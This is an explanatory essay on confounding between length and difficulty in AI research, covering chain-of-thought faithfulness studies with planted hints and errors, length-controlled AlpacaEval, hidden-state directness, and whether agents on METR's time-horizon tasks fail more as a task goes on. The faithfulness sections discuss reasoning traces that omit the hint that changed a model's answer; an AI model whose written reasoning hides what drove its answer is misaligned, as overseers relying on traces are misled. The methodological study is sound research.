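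The second result could produce the first. Suppose traces are 1,000 tokens long on easy questions and 5,000 on hard ones, whether or not they mention the hint. Suppose also that 40% of traces mention it on easy questions and 20% on hard ones. With 100 traces from easy questions and 100 from hard ones, those that mention the hint average about 2,330 tokens and those that don't average about 3,290. This gap appears even though length and faithfulness are unrelated on any one question.

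*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found little difference in trace length. Among 10,506 cases in which 12 open models followed a misleading hint, the median trace had 4,832 tokens when both the trace and the answer mentioned the hint, 4,276 when only the trace did, and 4,348 when neither did. A within-model comparison found no significant difference between the first two groups. This comparison controls for how much each model writes, but each model's cases still come from different questions.

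Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, which adds another link between detected mentions and trace length. The keywords for some hints are ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern". If one appears by accident in 5% of 1,000-token stretches, it will appear in about 10% of 2,000-token traces and 40% of 10,000-token traces. The search would then overstate how often long traces mention the hint.

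Repeated sampling would help here too. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) drew 128 samples per question and calculated how the results changed with the number considered. When given a hint from a professor, gemma-3-4b-it had a score for producing a faithful trace that approached 0.9 with 16 samples, far above its score with one. The same model can evidently mention a hint in one attempt at a question and omit it in another. Comparing the lengths of attempts at the same question would remove the effect of difficulty, although a longer trace would still have more room for a mention.

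Several samples are also needed to tell whether the hint had any effect. Angdembay and colleagues collected questions that a model got wrong at first and right after a hint, with no mention of the hint in the trace. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Many of the original changes may therefore have been due to chance, and a trace isn't unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes resampling from different points in a trace, which can show where a hint begins to shift the distribution of answers.

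### From decorative to load-bearing

The strongest claim about difficulty comes from Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the written step was "decorative", at least for that answer. If the final answer was wrong, they counted it as error propagation and called the trace "load-bearing".

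They used GSM8K, MMLU and a collection of harder reasoning tasks, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH):

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| | MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| | BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| | MMLU | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| | BBH | 40.1% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 5.1% |
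| | MMLU | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| | BBH | 20.2% | 16.8% |

For each model, error propagation is higher on the benchmarks where accuracy is lower. Jia and Mu fitted a logistic regression to 28,584 of Gemma's continuations and report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained deviance (deviance is roughly the counterpart of variance for this kind of regression). The type of planted error, numerical or verbal, accounts for 0.8%, and its interaction with difficulty accounts for 0.4%.

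These percentages are shares of the deviance the regression explains, and a rough calculation from the reported error rates suggests that all three terms together explain only about 11% of the total. The 98.8% therefore means that difficulty explained far more than the type of error did, not that difficulty almost completely determines whether a model follows a wrong step.

More importantly, the regression has no measure of difficulty for individual questions. It codes GSM8K as the lowest level of difficulty, followed by MMLU, most of BBH, and finally BBH's multistep arithmetic. GSM8K asks for a number, MMLU offers four options, and BBH mixes formats, so the regression can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effects of answer format or other differences between the benchmarks.

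The table suggests that this matters. Error propagation on GSM8K was low for all three models, although their accuracy there ranged from 38.5% to 86.5%. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BBH had similar accuracy (55.3% and 57.9%), but error propagation was 12.4% for Llama and 40.9% for Gemma. Something about GSM8K other than its difficulty seems to make answers less sensitive to planted errors, although the models also differ, and R1-Distill had finished its main reasoning before the errors were planted.

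The type of error also matters more than 0.8% suggests. These are Gemma's rates of error propagation when Jia and Mu crossed the two factors on arithmetic:

| Planted error | GSM8K | BBH multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

On the harder task, numerical errors propagated far more than verbal ones. Moving to the harder task raised error propagation by 61 points for numerical errors but only 12 for verbal errors. The regression could hardly detect this interaction because its multistep-arithmetic level contains only numerical errors.

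Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence for an effect of difficulty, because every question has four options. Gemma's error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, one of its best subjects, to 53.7% in global facts. Format can't explain that range, but topic could, because the comparison is still between different questions.

The experiment also counts any wrong final answer as propagation. On a hard question, almost any change to the trace might cause an error, whether or not the model relied on the planted step. Gemma's ordinary error rates on MMLU and BBH were 25.2% and 42.1%, very close to its rates of error propagation. The experiment used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so fresh attempts at those should fail less often than the ordinary rates, but the sensitivity of hard questions to any change could still explain part of the gradient.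 Scoring errors also inflated the gradient. When two annotators checked a random sample, the propagation rates were 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BBH, which is the same order but a narrower range.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different intervention. Of its four datasets, RiceChem was the one where models were least accurate and relied most on their written intermediate results. Hard questions therefore seem to make models depend more on their written reasoning, but in the hint experiments, hard questions made traces less likely to mention what had influenced the answer. Whether difficulty raises or lowers "faithfulness" depends on which of these one measures.

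### A within-question version

Question fixed effects would absorb difficulty if there were only one model, but the same question can be harder for one model than for another. A researcher could run several models on the same questions, estimate how often each model fails each question from at least 16 ordinary attempts, and then plant the errors in separate attempts. With m for the model and i for the question, the regression would be

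P(wrong after planted error) = α_i + δ_m + β × (failure rate of model m on question i)

With an intercept α_i for each question and δ_m for each model, the slope β shows whether a model is more likely to follow an error on a question that is unusually hard for that model. Jia and Mu ran three models on the same benchmarks but took only one deterministic answer per question, so they have no failure rates for individual questions.

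The researcher should also replace the chosen step with a correct rewording, let the model continue, and subtract the resulting error rate to remove the effect of fragility. All the models should receive the same partial solution with the same error, because otherwise a model that writes clearer steps may get a more damaging error. The drawback is that the models would be continuing a trace they didn't write.

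Researchers can also vary difficulty while keeping the format fixed. Bentham and colleagues did this with addition problems of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, although they used their same-answer score rather than planted errors.

The existing data can support within-question claims about the effect of an error's position. Jia and Mu planted errors a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the same traces, and error propagation fell from 33.5% to 27.4% to 22.5%. Difficulty can't easily explain this, since each question was tested with errors at all three positions. Part of the decline is mechanical, because a later error has fewer steps left to affect.

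### What longer explanations do to readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. If explanations tend to be longer for harder questions, as traces do, readers may be most confident in the answers that are most likely to be wrong.

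In a preregistered trial, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (*Explaining Too Much?*, 2026) randomly assigned 559 people to one of three versions of an AI assistant. Each person solved ten logic problems of the kind used in law school admissions. One group saw only the model's answer, one saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and one saw a full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to see the answer.

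People who saw summaries did no better on the problems than those who saw only answers, but they trusted the assistant more and found it more appealing to use. People who saw full traces did worse. All three groups overestimated their own performance, and the full-trace group overestimated it most. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both kinds of trace would improve performance.

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full traces, so the third group used gpt-oss-20b instead. The researchers chose problems on which the two models performed equally well. This controls for the accuracy of the answers but not for differences in how the models write. The third group also differed in that the answer was hidden. Its lower performance could therefore come from the length of the traces, their style or the extra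 button.

Randomising what people see makes the groups of readers alike, so a difference between them shows how an explanation affects readers. It can't show whether answers with long explanations are more often right, because that depends only on the model, not the reader. A designer deciding whether to display traces needs the randomised comparison, while a user deciding whether to distrust a long explanation needs the correlation between length and correctness.

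### Controlling for length in a ranking

Language models that act as judges also tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval ranks chat models by having a judge compare each model's answers with a baseline model's answers to the same 805 instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adjust the ranking with a logistic regression. For model m, baseline b and instruction x,

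P(m wins) = logistic[θ_m − θ_b + φ_m tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x]

The θ terms are the models' general quality. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is its standard deviation, and the tanh function limits the influence of extreme differences. In the last term, γ_x is the instruction's difficulty, which is the same for all models, and ψ is how strongly each model's quality depends on that difficulty. The adjusted win rate is the average predicted probability over all the instructions when ΔL is set to zero.

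Both answers respond to the same instruction, so its difficulty alone can't favour either one. But one model may write more and lose more often on hard instructions. Without the last term, the regression would attribute some of those losses to length.

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by telling the baseline model to be concise or verbose. Its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Like pairing traces by plan, the adjustment can still remove too much, since an answer is sometimes longer because it contains more useful information.

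### Length and the path of hidden states

Length also affects measurements of a model's internal states, as in the reversal that *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* reports after adjusting for trace length. The measure there is

directness = (distance from first state to last) / (total length of the path)

A random walk shows how strongly length can affect directness. With N equal steps, the path length grows with N but the distance from the start grows roughly with √N, so directness is about 1/√N. It falls from about 0.1 after 100 steps to 0.01 after 10,000, even though every step is generated the same way.

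In six reasoning models working on programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73. Adjusting for trace length changed it to +0.41, a reversal much like Simpson's paradox. The adjustment regressed each problem's average directness on the logarithm of its average trace length, then correlated the residuals with difficulty. For matched models without reasoning training, the adjusted correlation was −0.04. In mathematics, the reasoning models' adjusted median was only +0.05.

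An adjusted correlation like this can be fragile. Write r_QD for the correlation of difficulty with directness, r_QL for that of difficulty with length, and r_LD for that of length with directness. In a linear version of the calculation, the adjusted correlation is

(r_QD − r_QL r_LD) / √(1 − r_LD²)

Suppose r_QD is −0.73 and r_LD is −0.95. If r_QL is 0.90, the adjusted correlation is +0.40, but if r_QL is 0.75, it is −0.06. The numerator is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in r_QL can remove the sign reversal.

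The paper's robustness checks show some of this sensitivity. Replacing log N with 1 / √N hardly changed the models' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original results). Taking the logarithm of directness as well gave results unrelated to the originals (−0.003), and matching problems in bins of similar length gave a correlation of −0.62. The gap between reasoning models and their counterparts on programming problems appeared under all four methods, but its size varied, so the existence of the gap is better supported than the specific value of +0.41.

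The published correction estimates the effect of length by comparing problems, so if difficulty itself changes directness, the correction attributes some of that change to length. Repeated attempts could improve it. The team ran each model five times on every problem, so it could estimate the effect of length from differences between runs on the same problem, where difficulty is constant, and use that estimate to adjust the problem averages. Even this estimate might not reflect a purely mechanical effect, since a run that takes a wrong turn may be both longer and less direct.

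## Do AI agents fail more as a task goes on, or are long tasks harder?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. This may be because an agent becomes more likely to fail the longer it works on a task (a within-task effect), or because long tasks are harder from the first step (a between-task effect).

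### METR's time-horizon curve

The best-known data on this question come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's "human time". An agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

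S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time and β is how steeply success falls. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent can work, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

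METR measures a task's length by the time a human takes to complete it. That time is the same for every attempt at the task, unlike the number of actions an agent takes, so any comparison of lengths on METR's curve is between different tasks.

### From a half-life to a declining hazard

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate of failure at a given moment among the cases that haven't failed yet.

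Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied this to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute of human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This would happen if a task consisted of many small steps with the same chance of failure, and one failed step ruined the whole attempt. The agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should then be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was about 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

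Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s sets the overall failure rate. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, falls over time when κ is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. The Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's overall, as each fitted better on seven models.

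Every model came out below 1, which persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. If the new reading is right, an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second.

### How mixing tasks imitates a declining hazard

Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent's chance of getting through each hour is 90% on an easy task and 40% on a hard one, no matter how long it has been working.

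| Human time | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success, all tasks | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65.0% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 39.7% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 3% | 34.1% | 14% |

The apparent hazard falls by more than half, although the agent's risk of failure stays constant within each task. Easy tasks account for 69% of the successes at one hour and 96% at four hours, so the overall curve increasingly reflects their low failure rate.

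Statisticians call an unobserved multiplier on a unit's hazard its frailty, and here it is the difficulty of a task beyond what its human time would suggest. The effect is familiar from engineering. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) credits Proschan with proving that a mixture of units with different constant failure rates has a declining one, which is one reason why a fleet of hard drives seems to fail most when new. If the constant hazards follow a gamma distribution with mean θ and variance θβ, where β is now a measure of spread, *Normalised Local Hazard Plots* (2026) gives the observed hazard at time s as

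θ / (1 + βs)

With no spread, β is zero and the observed hazard stays at θ. More spread makes it fall faster.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Hamilton warned that length and difficulty are hard to separate in these data. The possibility weakens the argument that persuaded Ord, because all the models attempted the same kinds of task, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks would push κ below 1 for every model. People's lower κ might likewise come from pooling people of different ability.

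Direct evidence also shows that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI models. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. METR's 30-minute tasks probably just happen not to be much harder than its 2-minute ones. It would be odd if an agent's risk of failure instead almost vanished at minute 2 of every task and returned at minute 30.

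### What the curve cannot settle

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out exactly how little the curve shows. Give each task a frailty Z, and let k be the shape of the hazard within a task, with the same meaning as κ. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k)

Zhao shows that a Weibull curve with shape κ can come from any within-task shape k that is at least κ. Mixing tasks can lower the apparent shape but never raise it, so the fitted κ is only a lower limit on k. A κ of 0.6 could come from a hazard that falls within each task (k = 0.6), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the fitted κ was 0.53.

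The same limit applies to METR's curve, with β in place of κ. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. That corresponds to a β between about 0.77 and 1, so constant hazards within tasks could produce all of these curves. Testing more tasks would make the curve more precise but wouldn't show whether the hazard changes within a task.

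### Agreement between attempts

Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. If two attempts are independent given the task, both succeed with probability p², and

p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t / s)^k)

This is the chance that a single attempt succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. The curve for two successes is therefore the single-attempt curve shifted by 1/k doublings of human time. The shift is exactly one doubling if the hazard is constant (k = 1), two doublings if k is 0.5, and half a doubling (a factor of 1.41) if k is 2.

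The two-group example follows this rule. On one-hour tasks, two attempts both succeed 81% of the time on easy tasks and 16% on hard ones. The average, 48.5%, equals the single-attempt success rate at two hours. If all one-hour tasks were instead equally hard and the decline in the table happened within tasks, two attempts would both succeed only 42% of the time (0.65²). The ordinary curve doesn't fall that low until about 2.6 hours, and this shift of more than one doubling would indicate a declining hazard.

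The estimated two-success rate for a task is the share of all pairs of attempts in which both attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds in four of eight attempts has 6 such pairs out of 28, or 21%.

Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model in METR's data attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human.

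### The first hour of a long task

Even a precise estimate of k describes the hazard within a task only if the task's first steps are as hard as a task made up of those steps alone. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It is almost impossible to check with METR's data, because METR records only whether an attempt succeeded at the end, and each task has one length.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 48% of two-hour tasks, and that tasks of the same length are equally hard. These success rates could arise in at least two ways. The agent may get through the first hour of a two-hour task 80% of the time and, if it gets that far, the second hour 60% of the time, so its risk of failure rises as the task goes on. Or two-hour tasks may be harder from the start, and the agent gets through each hour about 69% of the time.

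Zhao proves that this problem is general. If success rates fall as tasks get longer, one can usually draw a single survival curve through the results and treat every short task as the beginning of a longer one, whatever actually happened early in the long tasks. Data on final outcomes can refute this assumption in special cases, such as when longer tasks have higher success rates. But they don't reveal the most plausible violation, in which the early steps of longer tasks are harder, because that only makes the curve steeper.

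### Asking for twice as many steps

Zhao tested the assumption with a task in which every step has a checkable answer. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and the model repeatedly multiplies by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. If the starting number is 2 and the first coefficients are 3 and 1, the first answer is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version, so their first 24 steps are identical.

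There were four preregistered experiments, each with 100 new problems and eight attempts per problem at each length. (Zhao dated and froze the plans before seeing the outcomes but did not deposit them with an outside registry.) Three used Qwen3-8B, and the fourth used gpt-oss-20b with 48 and 96 steps, because 48 steps had been too easy for it to fail early. The table shows how much less often the model got all the shared steps right in the longer version:

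| Experiment | Model | Shared steps | Drop in accuracy (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

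In the pilot, for instance, 697 of 800 attempts got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48, so the prefix assumption fails on this task. These comparisons are within-instance, and the experimenter set the length, so neither problem difficulty nor a bad start explains the drop.

A longer task differs in more than the number of steps requested, because its prompt also contains longer lists. Zhao separated these by adding versions that told the model to output only the first values, with either short or long lists:

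| Change | Drop, Qwen3-8B (points) | Drop, gpt-oss-20b (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the "output only" instruction | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Lengthening the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Requesting all the steps and dropping the instruction | 1.3 | 11.4 |

Longer lists accounted for the largest part of the total for both models, and about half of it for gpt-oss. For Qwen, they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. But the model produced 1.42 times as many tokens in attempts with the longer lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether it had trouble finding the right entry or made mistakes because it reasoned for longer.

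Requesting more steps had a clear effect only on gpt-oss. At 96 steps, gpt-oss gave no readable answer in 69 of its 800 attempts, and Zhao counted these as failures. If all 69 were counted as right on the shared steps, the total drop would still be at least 22.8 points, but the part due to requesting more steps could be as small as 2.7 points.

The experiments also show that failures on this task become more frequent as an attempt goes on. If the average hazard never rose, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was on average 49.5 points lower than that square. This check uses only attempts at the 48-step version, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption, but it shows a rise only for some of the problems.

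The later steps weren't harder in themselves. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct value at step 24 and presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell to that of a short task. Dividing the task in half would therefore help, provided that something verifies the value passed to the second half. It would not help if the hazard were constant and independent of task length, because the chances of completing the two halves would multiply to the chance of completing the undivided task.

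All of this evidence comes from two open models doing one arithmetic task without tools. It shows that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how much it fails for agents that write software.

### METR's attempts, reanalysed

Zhao also applied the two-success method to METR's public data, which come in an older release with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so the results from one aren't an independent replication of the results from the other.

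In none of the main analyses was the 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, so there was no evidence of a declining hazard for any model. For many of the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the interval was entirely below 1, which suggests a rising one. The table counts them:

| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of attempts | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
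| Pairs of attempts from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people completed under timing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the newer release, 1/k was 0.46, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.76, which would make k about 2.2. At that value, two attempts at a one-hour task would both succeed about as often as one attempt at an 83-minute task.

The estimates assume that attempts at the same task are independent. If a server problem made several attempts fail together, their results would agree because of the server rather than the task's difficulty, and the hazard would seem to rise. Comparing attempts from different batches reduces this risk, but Zhao's test for such correlation has little statistical power. The method also assumes that the spread of task difficulty is the same at every length, that METR's curve has the right form, and that the choice of which tasks to rerun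 did not depend on the results.

Errors in the human times would usually have the opposite effect. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true value, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Random errors flatten the curve, so the same drop in success corresponds to a larger shift and a smaller k. A uniform error doesn't matter, because it moves both curves equally. However, the rising hazard disappears from the newer release when the analysis includes only tasks with timed human completions. Zhao doesn't identify the reason, which leaves the result for the newest models in the data fragile.

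The prefix assumption is the larger obstacle. Zhao describes a concurrent anonymous paper that reached similar results from METR's data, with corrected shapes above 1. That paper also showed that if a task's hazard grows as a power of its length, data on final outcomes measure the sum of that power and k. GPT-5's 2.2 could therefore come from a constant hazard within each task (k = 1) and a hazard per minute that grows with task length to the power of 1.2. The data can't distinguish this from a hazard that rises within each task, so METR's curve supports the claim that long tasks are harder for agents overall, but not that agents fail more as a task goes on.

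Other concurrent work that Zhao cites makes a length effect more plausible. Li and colleagues found that models become less accurate on independent subtasks when one prompt combines them. Zhao saw a smaller drop of 3.6 points in a version of the arithmetic task where no step depended on the previous one. A longer task can therefore lower accuracy on its early steps even when errors cannot compound.

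### What checkpoints would add

A checkpoint is a fixed point in a task where the evaluator records whether the attempt is still on track. Suppose one task is to write a program that reads a file format, and a longer task is to write the same program and then build a search tool on top of it. Running the same tests on the file reader in both tasks would show whether the longer task makes the first part harder.

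The most informative design gives the same agent both versions of each task several times. If length has no effect on the shared part, each task's difference in success rate on that part is equally likely to be positive or negative. The evaluator can therefore flip the signs of these differences at random many times and count how often the average is at least as large as the one observed. This test is exact even with few tasks, provided the attempts are independent and the evaluator chooses the checkpoint in advance.

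Giving each task at only one length takes fewer runs and may be enough. When Zhao randomly assigned half of the 100 arithmetic problems to the short length and half to the long length, the comparison detected the effect in all 200 splits of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of another. But this method can miss changes that cancel out, such as when a longer prompt makes half the tasks easier and the other half harder.

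Checkpoints a quarter and halfway through a long task would help to show whether agents fail more as a task goes on or long tasks are harder. An evaluator can compare the chance of passing both checkpoints with the square of the chance of passing the first, as Zhao did with steps 24 and 48. If the chance of passing both is lower than the square on average, the hazard rises during at least some tasks of that length.

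It may be hard to find good checkpoints for the tasks where the answer matters most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. Two agents designing an experiment may have nothing comparable finished after the first day, even if both eventually succeed. An evaluator could require an intermediate product, such as a written plan or a working prototype. This requirement may change how the agents work, so it has to be the same in the short and long versions of the task.
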